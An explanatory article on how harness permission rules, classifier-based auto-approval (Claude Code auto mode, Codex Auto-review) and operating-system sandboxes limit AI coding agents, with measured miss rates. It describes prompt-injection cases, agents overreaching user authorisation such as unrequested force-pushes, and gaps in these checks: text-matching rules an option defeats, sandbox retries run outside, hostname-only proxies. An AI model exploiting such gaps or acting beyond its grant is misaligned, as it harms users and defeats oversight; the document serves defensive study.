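# Permissions, sandboxes and agency: how software limits what AI agents can do

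## How a model's output becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it has finished a task that a person set. The model produces only text. An ordinary program called the harness reads that text, carries out the operations requested in it and returns the results to the model. Those operations can delete files, spend money or send messages on systems that many people share, so the makers and users of agents place limits on them. The limits can be rules in the harness, sandboxes (enforced boundaries on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach), narrow credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that services accept as proof of authority) or policies on where data may go. What each limit can stop depends on where it applies between the model's text and the resulting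 action.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

1. The harness sends the model a prompt. It contains the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carry out an operation with stated arguments.
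3. The harness reads the tool call and runs the operation.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

Bolin (2026) described a case from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a call to the "shell" tool, specifying the folder to work in and a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation under the same call number, and queries the model again. At the end, the model reports that it has added the diagram, but Bolin pointed out that a coding agent's main output is often the changed files on the user's machine rather than the message.

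The model's text becomes an action at step 3, when the harness starts a process. The operating system normally gives that process the identity of whoever started the harness. If the command contacts an outside service, it presents a credential, usually the user's own. Neither the operating system nor the service has a field to record that a language model proposed the command.

Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers. The model can make several rounds of tool calls there before the user's application receives anything, so a check in that application cannot interrupt them.

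The harness also controls what information about the task the model receives. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and when the conversation grows too long, Bolin explained, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. After that, a restriction the user typed at the start reaches the model only if the shorter version includes it.

### The bug-fix task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in her team's product, a routine request. The agent can use her shell (the program that runs typed commands on her laptop) and her repository token (a credential that lets its holder read and change the team's shared code). It must find the bug, install packages, run the tests and push a branch (upload a separate line of changes for colleagues to review). ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a software-engineering blog article, lists the steps that one line about a bug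 can set off: reading several files, running tests, editing, running the tests again, fixing a style error, running the tests a final time and making a commit.

| Step | What it touches | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report and the code | The project folder, and any other file the developer's account can open; the harness sends what it reads to the model's provider | Colleagues and customers whose data or passwords are in those files |
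| Install packages | A public package registry, and the laptop, where installation scripts run under the developer's account | Everyone who later builds the product with the new packages |
| Run the tests | Whatever the tests use: local files, perhaps a shared test database | Anyone working on the same database |
| Edit the code | Files in the project folder | Nobody, until the push |
| Push the branch | The team repository, through the token | Reviewers, and the build servers that start work on a new branch with credentials of their own |

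The developer asked only for a bug fix. She did not list these effects and probably could not have. Four words help distinguish what she can do, what she has handed over and what she has agreed to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, defines them roughly as follows.

*Authority* is everything a person or program is able and allowed to reach and change. Here, that means all the files the developer's account can open and all the repositories her token covers. A *permission* is a single rule within that authority, such as one allowing writes to the project folder. A *grant* is the part of her authority that she gives the agent for this task, with conditions. For example, the agent may work in this folder and push to a new branch, but may not change the main branch. An *approval* is an explicit yes from her, or from an automatic reviewer, to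 one action or to a wider grant, for example before the agent installs a package nobody had mentioned.

Problems arise when the developer means to give the agent limited permissions but the software lets it use nearly all of hers. Zhou and Zhang also warn that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a customer record to reproduce the bug does not include permission to paste that record into a bug report.

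### Three places to put a limit

One condition of that grant is that the agent must not push to the main branch, the version the team builds its product from. The developer can put this limit in three places.

A user can write a rule for a coding agent as an instruction. Coding agents read files of standing instructions at the start of each session. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the file is called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration".

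A user can set a rule in the harness that blocks pushes to the main branch. The harness checks each tool call against the rule before running it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the harness enforces such rules, not the model. An instruction in the prompt changes what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows.

Or she can have the operating system or the service enforce the limit, below the harness. If the repository's host refuses all direct pushes to the main branch, it makes no difference which program sent the request or why.

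Codex applies the same limit in two of these places. According to Bolin, the harness inserts text before the user's first message that tells the model which folders it can write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask for permission. The sandbox is separate and would block a forbidden write even without this text, but the model would waste some steps on blocked attempts. If Codex used only the text, preventing the write would depend on the model following it.

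*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model follows a rule it was trained on only with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. The same prompt can produce different outputs because the software picks each word partly at random. Engineers can prove properties of a small piece of conventional code, but nobody can prove that a model will always follow a policy. The paper gives the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If a long task included 100 independent forbidden requests, the guard would refuse all of them only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). This figure is rough because real requests are not independent, and it is too high when an attacker is deliberately searching for the 1% that the guard misses.

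Instructions are still worth writing because they can express limits that no lower layer can. For example, a language model can interpret "Don't make the code harder to read", but an operating system has no way to enforce it. A harness rule works on the text of a command and its arguments. The operating system handles file accesses and network connections, and cannot distinguish a harmless test from a destructive one if both write to the same folder. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents that operate a browser. They note that a policy about clicks and keystrokes is too low-level to be very meaningful, while a policy about intentions may have nothing definite to check. Limits applied further from the model tend to be more reliable but less precise about the purpose of an action.

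A control on one tool may not cover another. Bolin noted that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach the same file through a built-in reading tool or a shell command, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

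### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists met most of these problems fifty years ago, when strangers began to share large machines and to run one another's programs.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the program does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could do so: by leaving a file in the owner's directory, sending a message to another process, encoding the data in the bill, or varying how heavily it uses the machine, which a second program can measure. He called channels of the last kind, which were not designed to carry information, covert channels.

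A program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but Lampson found that rule "quite impractical". He instead required that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined too. The bug-fix task runs into this requirement immediately, because an agent that must install packages has to contact a registry, and even a request for a package sends some information out. Lampson also noticed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, while a leak generally leaves none. This matters for agents because the developer will find out if the tests still fail, but she will see no sign on her screen that a password file was copied.

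Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which come up constantly in work on agents. *Least privilege* means a program should hold only the authority its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. *Complete mediation* means the system checks every access to every object. *Fail-safe defaults* means the system denies all access except what it lists as permitted, as an allowlist does. The paper recommends this default because a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something, and people complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed.

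They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. A harness that stores an "always allow" answer runs this risk. But they offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a design that breaks one may be acceptable if somebody has thought about why it does.

The third idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story". Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging output,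 the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not have directed it to the billing file because he had no capability for that file.

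*Ambient authority* makes such accidents easy. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On a Unix system, for example, a program presents no particular credential when it opens a file; the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. In the bug-fix task, without a sandbox, every command the harness starts can therefore open whatever the developer can open, including her private keys and her other projects, though the task requires none of them.

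### Prompt injection

Now suppose that the bug report, which anyone can file, ends with a line asking whoever fixes the bug to post the project's settings file, including its passwords, as a comment. A human developer would ignore the line or report it. The agent reads it in the same stream of text as the developer's request. If the model treats the line as an instruction, it produces a well-formed tool call, and the harness posts the file using the developer's token. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in a file, page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The agent has become a confused deputy, using one person's authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

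Codex labels each message with a role. Bolin describes the roles as marking how much weight the content should have, with the system's and developer's messages above the user's. But the model has to apply that weighting itself, so it can fail to follow the labels, as it can with any other instruction.

Agents can't ignore every instruction in what they read, because their work requires following some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting service. It finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The user would welcome this, even though text on a page changed what the agent did. Tool documentation steers an agent in the same way. They distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Web browsers face a similar problem with untrusted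 scripts, and manage it partly because each script usually comes from an identifiable address. It is much harder to establish where text inside a prompt came from, so defences try to track its source from outside the model or limit what an injected instruction could do.

### Why agents strain the old rules

Hardy's compiler did the same few things every day. Zhou and Zhang write that in a conventional system, programmers fix the pattern of calls in code and keep the controlling logic separate from untrusted data. An agent instead builds its sequence of calls as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with observations.

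The first problem is applying least privilege to agents. A phone app's developer declares which permissions the app needs, and an inspector can read the code to check. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such app or developer, only a request in plain language. "Comment on issue 745 that we're done" requires write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes, but by then the agent may have read text written by an attacker, which makes it a poor source for the new policy. In the bug-fix task, nobody knows which packages the fix requires until the agent has looked.

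An agent can have only the permissions its plan requires and still have too many, because the plan itself may use more access than the goal requires. The agent could reproduce the bug with invented data, or it could copy the customer database. The second plan needs all its permissions, but the first avoids the need for customer data. Zhou and Zhang therefore want permissions to be considered while the agent is still choosing a plan. Write Π(g) for the plans that would achieve goal g well enough, A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π in Π(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the plan needs nothing outside the grant, and should ask for more only if it finds none. This requires somebody to know what each plan will really access, and the table above suggests how hard that is for a single test run.

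Complete mediation, the principle that every access should be checked, is also hard to achieve because one tool call can set off many actions that the harness doesn't check. The harness checks the call "run the tests", and the tests then open hundreds of files and perhaps a database connection. One push to a code repository can start a chain of jobs on machines the harness has no contact with. A check that was right when the agent prepared an action may also be out of date when the action takes effect, because the developer has withdrawn her approval or another agent has already done the work.

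Like an agent, a person at a shell makes up the plan along the way, with full ambient authority, while reading web pages that strangers wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder already counted changes of access requested by running programs as a major source of complexity. They defined a *principal*, the entity that receives authorizations, as "the unit of accountability". In an interactive session, that meant a person who could be suspicious of an odd request and could be asked about it afterwards. An agent uses the principal's credentials but is not reliably suspicious of odd requests. The developer has to set the limits before anyone knows the plan, and the first limits she meets are usually the permission rules in the harness.

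## Permission rules and automatic checks inside the agent's program

The harness is the first piece of software that can refuse a tool call. It compares the call with a list of rules. If no rule covers the call, a session-wide setting determines whether the harness runs it, asks the user or sends it to a second model for a decision.

### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrower rule doesn't get priority, so if the developer denies all commands for her cloud account but allows one that lists files there, the harness still blocks the listing.

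Other products order the rules differently. Docker's *Permissions*, a documentation page for its agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Suppose a team allows all "git" commands and adds an ask rule for pushes. Claude Code would prompt before a push, while Docker's software would run it without asking. A team that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose a prompt it relied on.

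The rules match text. Claude Code splits a chain of commands and checks each one, and it ignores some harmless prefixes, such as a time limit before a test command. But a deny rule for "git push" doesn't match a command with an option between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the agent usually writes and isn't a security boundary around Git. Similarly, a rule against reading the project's settings file covers the built-in file tools and common commands that name the file, but not a Python script that opens it.

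Many restrictions that people write for agents can't be expressed as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that those controls could express 16.6% of the instructions, but a comparison with human annotators suggested that the true share was much lower. The classifier tended to count instructions that mentioned a command or file a rule could block, even if the rule couldn't express the full condition. For example, no rule can fully express "Never commit secrets", because permission patterns don't inspect the content of a commit.

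### From asking every time to asking never

The permission mode is the session's general setting. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six for Claude Code. Codex instead combines two settings, one that sets the sandbox's limits and another, which OpenAI calls the approval policy, that determines when Codex stops to ask for approval.

| What happens to a call no rule covers | Claude Code | Codex |
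|---|---|---|
| The agent may look but not edit | Plan mode, until the user approves a plan | Read-only sandbox |
| The harness asks about most actions | Manual mode | "Untrusted" policy: it asks about any command outside a trusted set |
| Routine work runs, the rest needs approval | "Accept edits" mode: edits and common file commands run inside the working folder | "On-request" policy: anything inside the sandbox runs |
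| A second model answers instead of the user | Auto mode | "On-request" policy with Auto-review |
| The harness never asks | "Don't ask" mode: it refuses whatever would have needed a prompt | "Never" policy: the sandbox still applies |
| Nearly all checks are off | "Bypass permissions" mode | Full access: no prompts and no sandbox |

Even in bypass mode, Claude Code applies deny rules and, by default, prompts the user before deleting a home folder or the root of the file system. However, the deletion check can miss a command, and Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated machines.

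Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user for approval based on the kind of action, while Codex asks when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox normally confines Codex to the project folder with the network off. The code editor Zed works more like Codex. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that the editor's agent can write inside the open project but needs approval to write elsewhere or contact a host. The user can approve one action, the rest of the conversation or all future requests of that kind. Zed also keeps ordinary tool permissions but describes them as of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script.

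### Why a rule for Python allows nearly everything

Suppose the developer gets tired of prompts and allows every command that begins with "python". Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. That code can delete a folder, read her password files, send data to any address or start other programs. It can even start programs she has denied by name, because the harness compares its rules only with the command that started Python. Without a sandbox, she has granted the agent nearly all of her account's authority. Rules that allow any Node.js command, or a tool whose job is to launch other commands, have the same effect.

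Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that allowed nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the proportion of users with a rule that allows nearly everything could be almost half or about a quarter. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

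A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to interpret because it counts people who turned off all checks together with people who stopped prompts for a single command, such as one that runs tests, which gives the agent far less freedom.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes "a sizable minority" of internal users who allow all commands beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches another instance of Codex with its checks turned off.

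### How auto mode sorts calls

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to keep some check on the agent's actions for people who would otherwise turn checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and attributes some of this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. Anthropic first released the mode as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and later versions extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan.

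A call can pass through three tiers:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search.
2. It lets through edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block the call. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and writes elsewhere on the machine.

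When auto mode starts, the harness suspends broad rules, such as the one for Python, that would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It restores them when auto mode ends. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that its writer didn't anticipate, and offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. Edits to files that can change what runs later, such as the shell's startup files and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when the user has a rule that allows them.

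The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Calls that pass the filter run. When it flags a call, a slower stage reads the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower stage is needed only for the few that look suspicious.

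The classifier's instructions are in ordinary language. Some blocks are absolute, including the one on sending private data outside. Others, such as the block on overwriting a repository's history, don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has asked for that exact action. A user who says "clean up the repo" hasn't authorized a force-push, the command that overwrites history, and neither has one who says "you can force-push" without naming the branch. The classifier also treats a restriction in the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But it rereads the conversation each time, so shortening the conversation can remove the restriction for both the classifier and the agent.

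In the bug-fix task, the edits to source files pass at the second tier. The classifier would normally allow the agent to install packages the project already lists and to push a new branch. It would also allow a push to the main branch, which the developer wanted to prevent. Anthropic's original defaults blocked such pushes, but the current documentation lists them as allowed. The developer therefore still needs the block at the repository host when using auto mode.

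### What the classifier reads

In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's explanations because an agent trying to finish a task can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. The harness removed tool results because prompt injection enters through them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, the classifier never receives that instruction. It receives only the agent's call, and a call that would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned is reason enough to block it.

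Anthropic tried a classifier that also read the explanations and results, but it did worse on the company's set of overreach cases. Another version, which read only tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never gave, it might have looked the number up or invented it. In later versions, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, and before a command that would discard work, the harness checks for unsaved changes and gives the classifier the result. CLAUDE.md is usually a file in the repository, so anyone who can change it can add text that the classifier will read. Anthropic closed a similar route by ignoring auto-mode settings stored in a project, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own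 exceptions.

A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. When it finds text that resembles an injected instruction, it adds a warning but doesn't remove the text. A successful attack therefore has to mislead the agent despite the warning and then produce a call that the classifier labels harmless.

### Subagents and refusals

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back. The subagent receives the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so any task in them looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. It then checks the subagent's calls as they happen and reviews the whole history at the end, in case something the subagent read has redirected it. If the classifier flags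 a problem in this final review, the harness still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top.

When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the refusal to the agent as the tool's result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. The agent usually tries something else. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations to get one through. When no user was present, the original version ended the process, but according to the current documentation, the agent now continues without running the blocked action.

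The harness also blocks an action if the classifier gives no usable answer, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published three measurements in March 2026. The first used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second used 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions taken to complete the user's task that go beyond what the user authorized. The third used 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

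| | Benign calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as much real overreach. Anthropic chose this balance because people would go back to bypass mode if the tool blocked one harmless call in twelve.

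The 17% rests on very few cases. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and a standard 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, this gives roughly 9% to 30%. The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of overreach. But they come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The true miss rate could therefore lie outside the interval.

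A false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still mean that most refusals are mistaken. If 10 of every 10,000 calls are real overreach, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless calls. So it matters that a refusal doesn't end the session and the agent only has to make another attempt.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a related request as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

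Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be less safe than carefully reviewing every command, though it is much safer than turning all checks off. It advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its case for making auto mode the default depends on how typical users behave, and it cites a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

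### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. When the agent would otherwise ask the user for permission to cross the sandbox boundary, a second Codex agent decides instead. The sandbox and approval policy stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own staff, but also requires them to keep the sandbox and restricts which sites Codex can contact.

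Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with 10,000 internal actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach and missed 9.7%. That seems better than auto mode's 17% miss rate, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. In synthetic prompt-injection tests, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers that figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious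 enough to refuse.

Auto-review checks fewer actions than Claude Code's auto mode does. For example, a command that deletes half the project folder never reaches Auto-review, because the deletion stays inside the sandbox, but auto mode would normally send that command to its classifier. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. They also don't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

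### Tests by outside groups

Two outside groups tested auto mode in work that Anthropic arranged and reported. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of general improvement.

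Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review.

Most of that difference comes from the models. Without any automatic check, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Codex's rate without checks was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the protections in the companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. If all 720 attempts were independent, the zero would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95%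 confidence. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios as independent raises the bound to about 4%.

Researchers outside both companies have instead asked how much a check would let an agent do if the agent tried. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 97 ordinary tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, and tested each defence with tool calls that the task didn't need. They weighted the calls by harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight (95% interval 26% to 34%). Four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%, and a plain list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent used them, allowed 36%.

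Auto mode interfered little with legitimate work. The share of tasks completed fell from 92.4% to 89.0%, and it refused only 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls. But Progent, one of the research systems, allowed about 10% with the same deciding model and didn't reduce task completion, though it refused more legitimate calls. Progent writes an allowlist for each task and updates it as results arrive.

These weren't coding tasks, and Sharma and colleagues had to instruct the agent to propose each call, which it sometimes didn't do. Even so, the result fits the design of auto mode, whose classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Least privilege would require it to block anything the task doesn't need, including actions that seem harmless.

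A second independent study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined what an approver can learn from a command. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes the usual command, "make clean && make". What that command deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. It may remove only the build files, or it may remove the source code and its history, and an approver that reads only the command cannot tell which.

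Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command's real effect. If the agent wrote the script that a command runs, the classifier can read the script in an earlier tool call. But a Makefile that was already in the project reaches the agent as a tool result, and the harness removes tool results from the conversation to protect the classifier from injected text. The classifier therefore can't see the code in the Makefile that a command will run.

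Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs a command in a container before a model decides whether to approve it. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and gives the model a short report. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the auto mode result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships.

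Caper can restore files but can't recall data that has left the machine, so it runs commands with the network off and reports any connection they attempt. Even this check therefore depends on a working sandbox.

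## Sandboxes that limit files, processes and network access

A rule in the harness can stop a command before it starts, but once the command is running, only the operating system can refuse what it does. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests, however harmless the command looked in the prompt.

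### What the kernel enforces

In the bug-fix task, the developer approves a single command, "run the tests". The test program may then start a compiler, a small web server and scripts from various packages. The approval prompt doesn't list these child processes, but the sandbox still covers them because a process inherits the limits of the process that started it. Anthropic lists harmful packages and compromised build scripts among the threats this reduces. The sandbox also makes broad permission rules, such as one that allows every Python command, less dangerous because Python can reach only what the sandbox allows.

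On Linux, Claude Code builds its sandbox with bubblewrap, a small open-source tool. Bubblewrap relies mainly on *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a process a private version of something the whole machine normally shares. According to Arch Linux's manual page, *bwrap*, bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree in its own namespace, and whoever launches it lists the folders to add. A command can't open a folder that isn't in this tree, and the launcher can make any folder read-only, according to GNU Guix's package description, *bubblewrap*. Other namespaces can hide the machine's other processes or replace its network. According to bubblewrap's documentation, a sandbox with its own network namespace has only a loopback device, through which a machine sends data to itself.

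Bubblewrap can also apply a *system-call filter*, which makes the kernel reject certain kinds of request. In Claude Code, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Without the filter, a sandboxed command might use a program outside the sandbox as a confused deputy, getting it to do something the command can't do itself.

ArchWiki's *Bubblewrap* adds that a child process can't gain more privileges than its parent, but warns that the tool doesn't provide a full sandbox by default. According to a copy of the documentation that Foleosoft hosts, its protection depends entirely on the settings at launch, and anything the launcher adds to the sandbox may offer a way to gain more privileges. Two products that use bubblewrap can therefore give very different protection.

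On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that leaves the ordinary file tree in place and has the kernel check each operation against a list of rules. Anthropic also publishes its sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which can enclose a whole application. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that on macOS the runtime checks for forbidden writes as they happen, so its rules also protect files that appear during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover the settings of a second repository that the agent downloads during a task.

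### Defaults and exceptions

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it runs only inside a Linux subsystem. Anthropic explains that when the sandbox is on, shell commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user forbids it. They can reach only the network addresses the user has allowed.

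Other products have different defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges. Aider, a coding agent, had no sandbox, while Codex ran in a container without network access.

Once turned on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The harness's own file and web tools follow permission rules instead. Outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points. To enclose all of these, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

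If the sandbox can't start, for example because the user hasn't installed bubblewrap, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An organisation can change the setting so that the program exits instead.

When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user sees a prompt, unless an allow rule matches the command, in which case the rule approves the retry as well. For example, a developer might allow all Python commands and rely on the sandbox to make that safe. If the sandbox blocks a script and the agent retries it outside, the script runs with the developer's full authority and no prompt. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so the classifier would review the retry. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns the retry off, and without it the sandbox is of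 limited value to anyone who has written broad allow rules.

### Network limits through a proxy

A sandbox without network access can't install packages, so Claude Code routes connections through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that contacts servers for sandboxed commands. A command can't reach the network any other way. On Linux, its network namespace has no connection to the real network, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

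1. It compares the name of the requested host with an allowlist, which starts empty, and with a list of forbidden hosts.
2. If the host is on neither list, the command waits for a decision. Depending on the permission mode and other settings, that comes from the user, a classifier or a fixed rule.
3. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own machine, unless the user has allowed that too.
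4. It passes the data in both directions.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can identify the host a command requests but not the data the command sends. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get around a check based only on the hostname.

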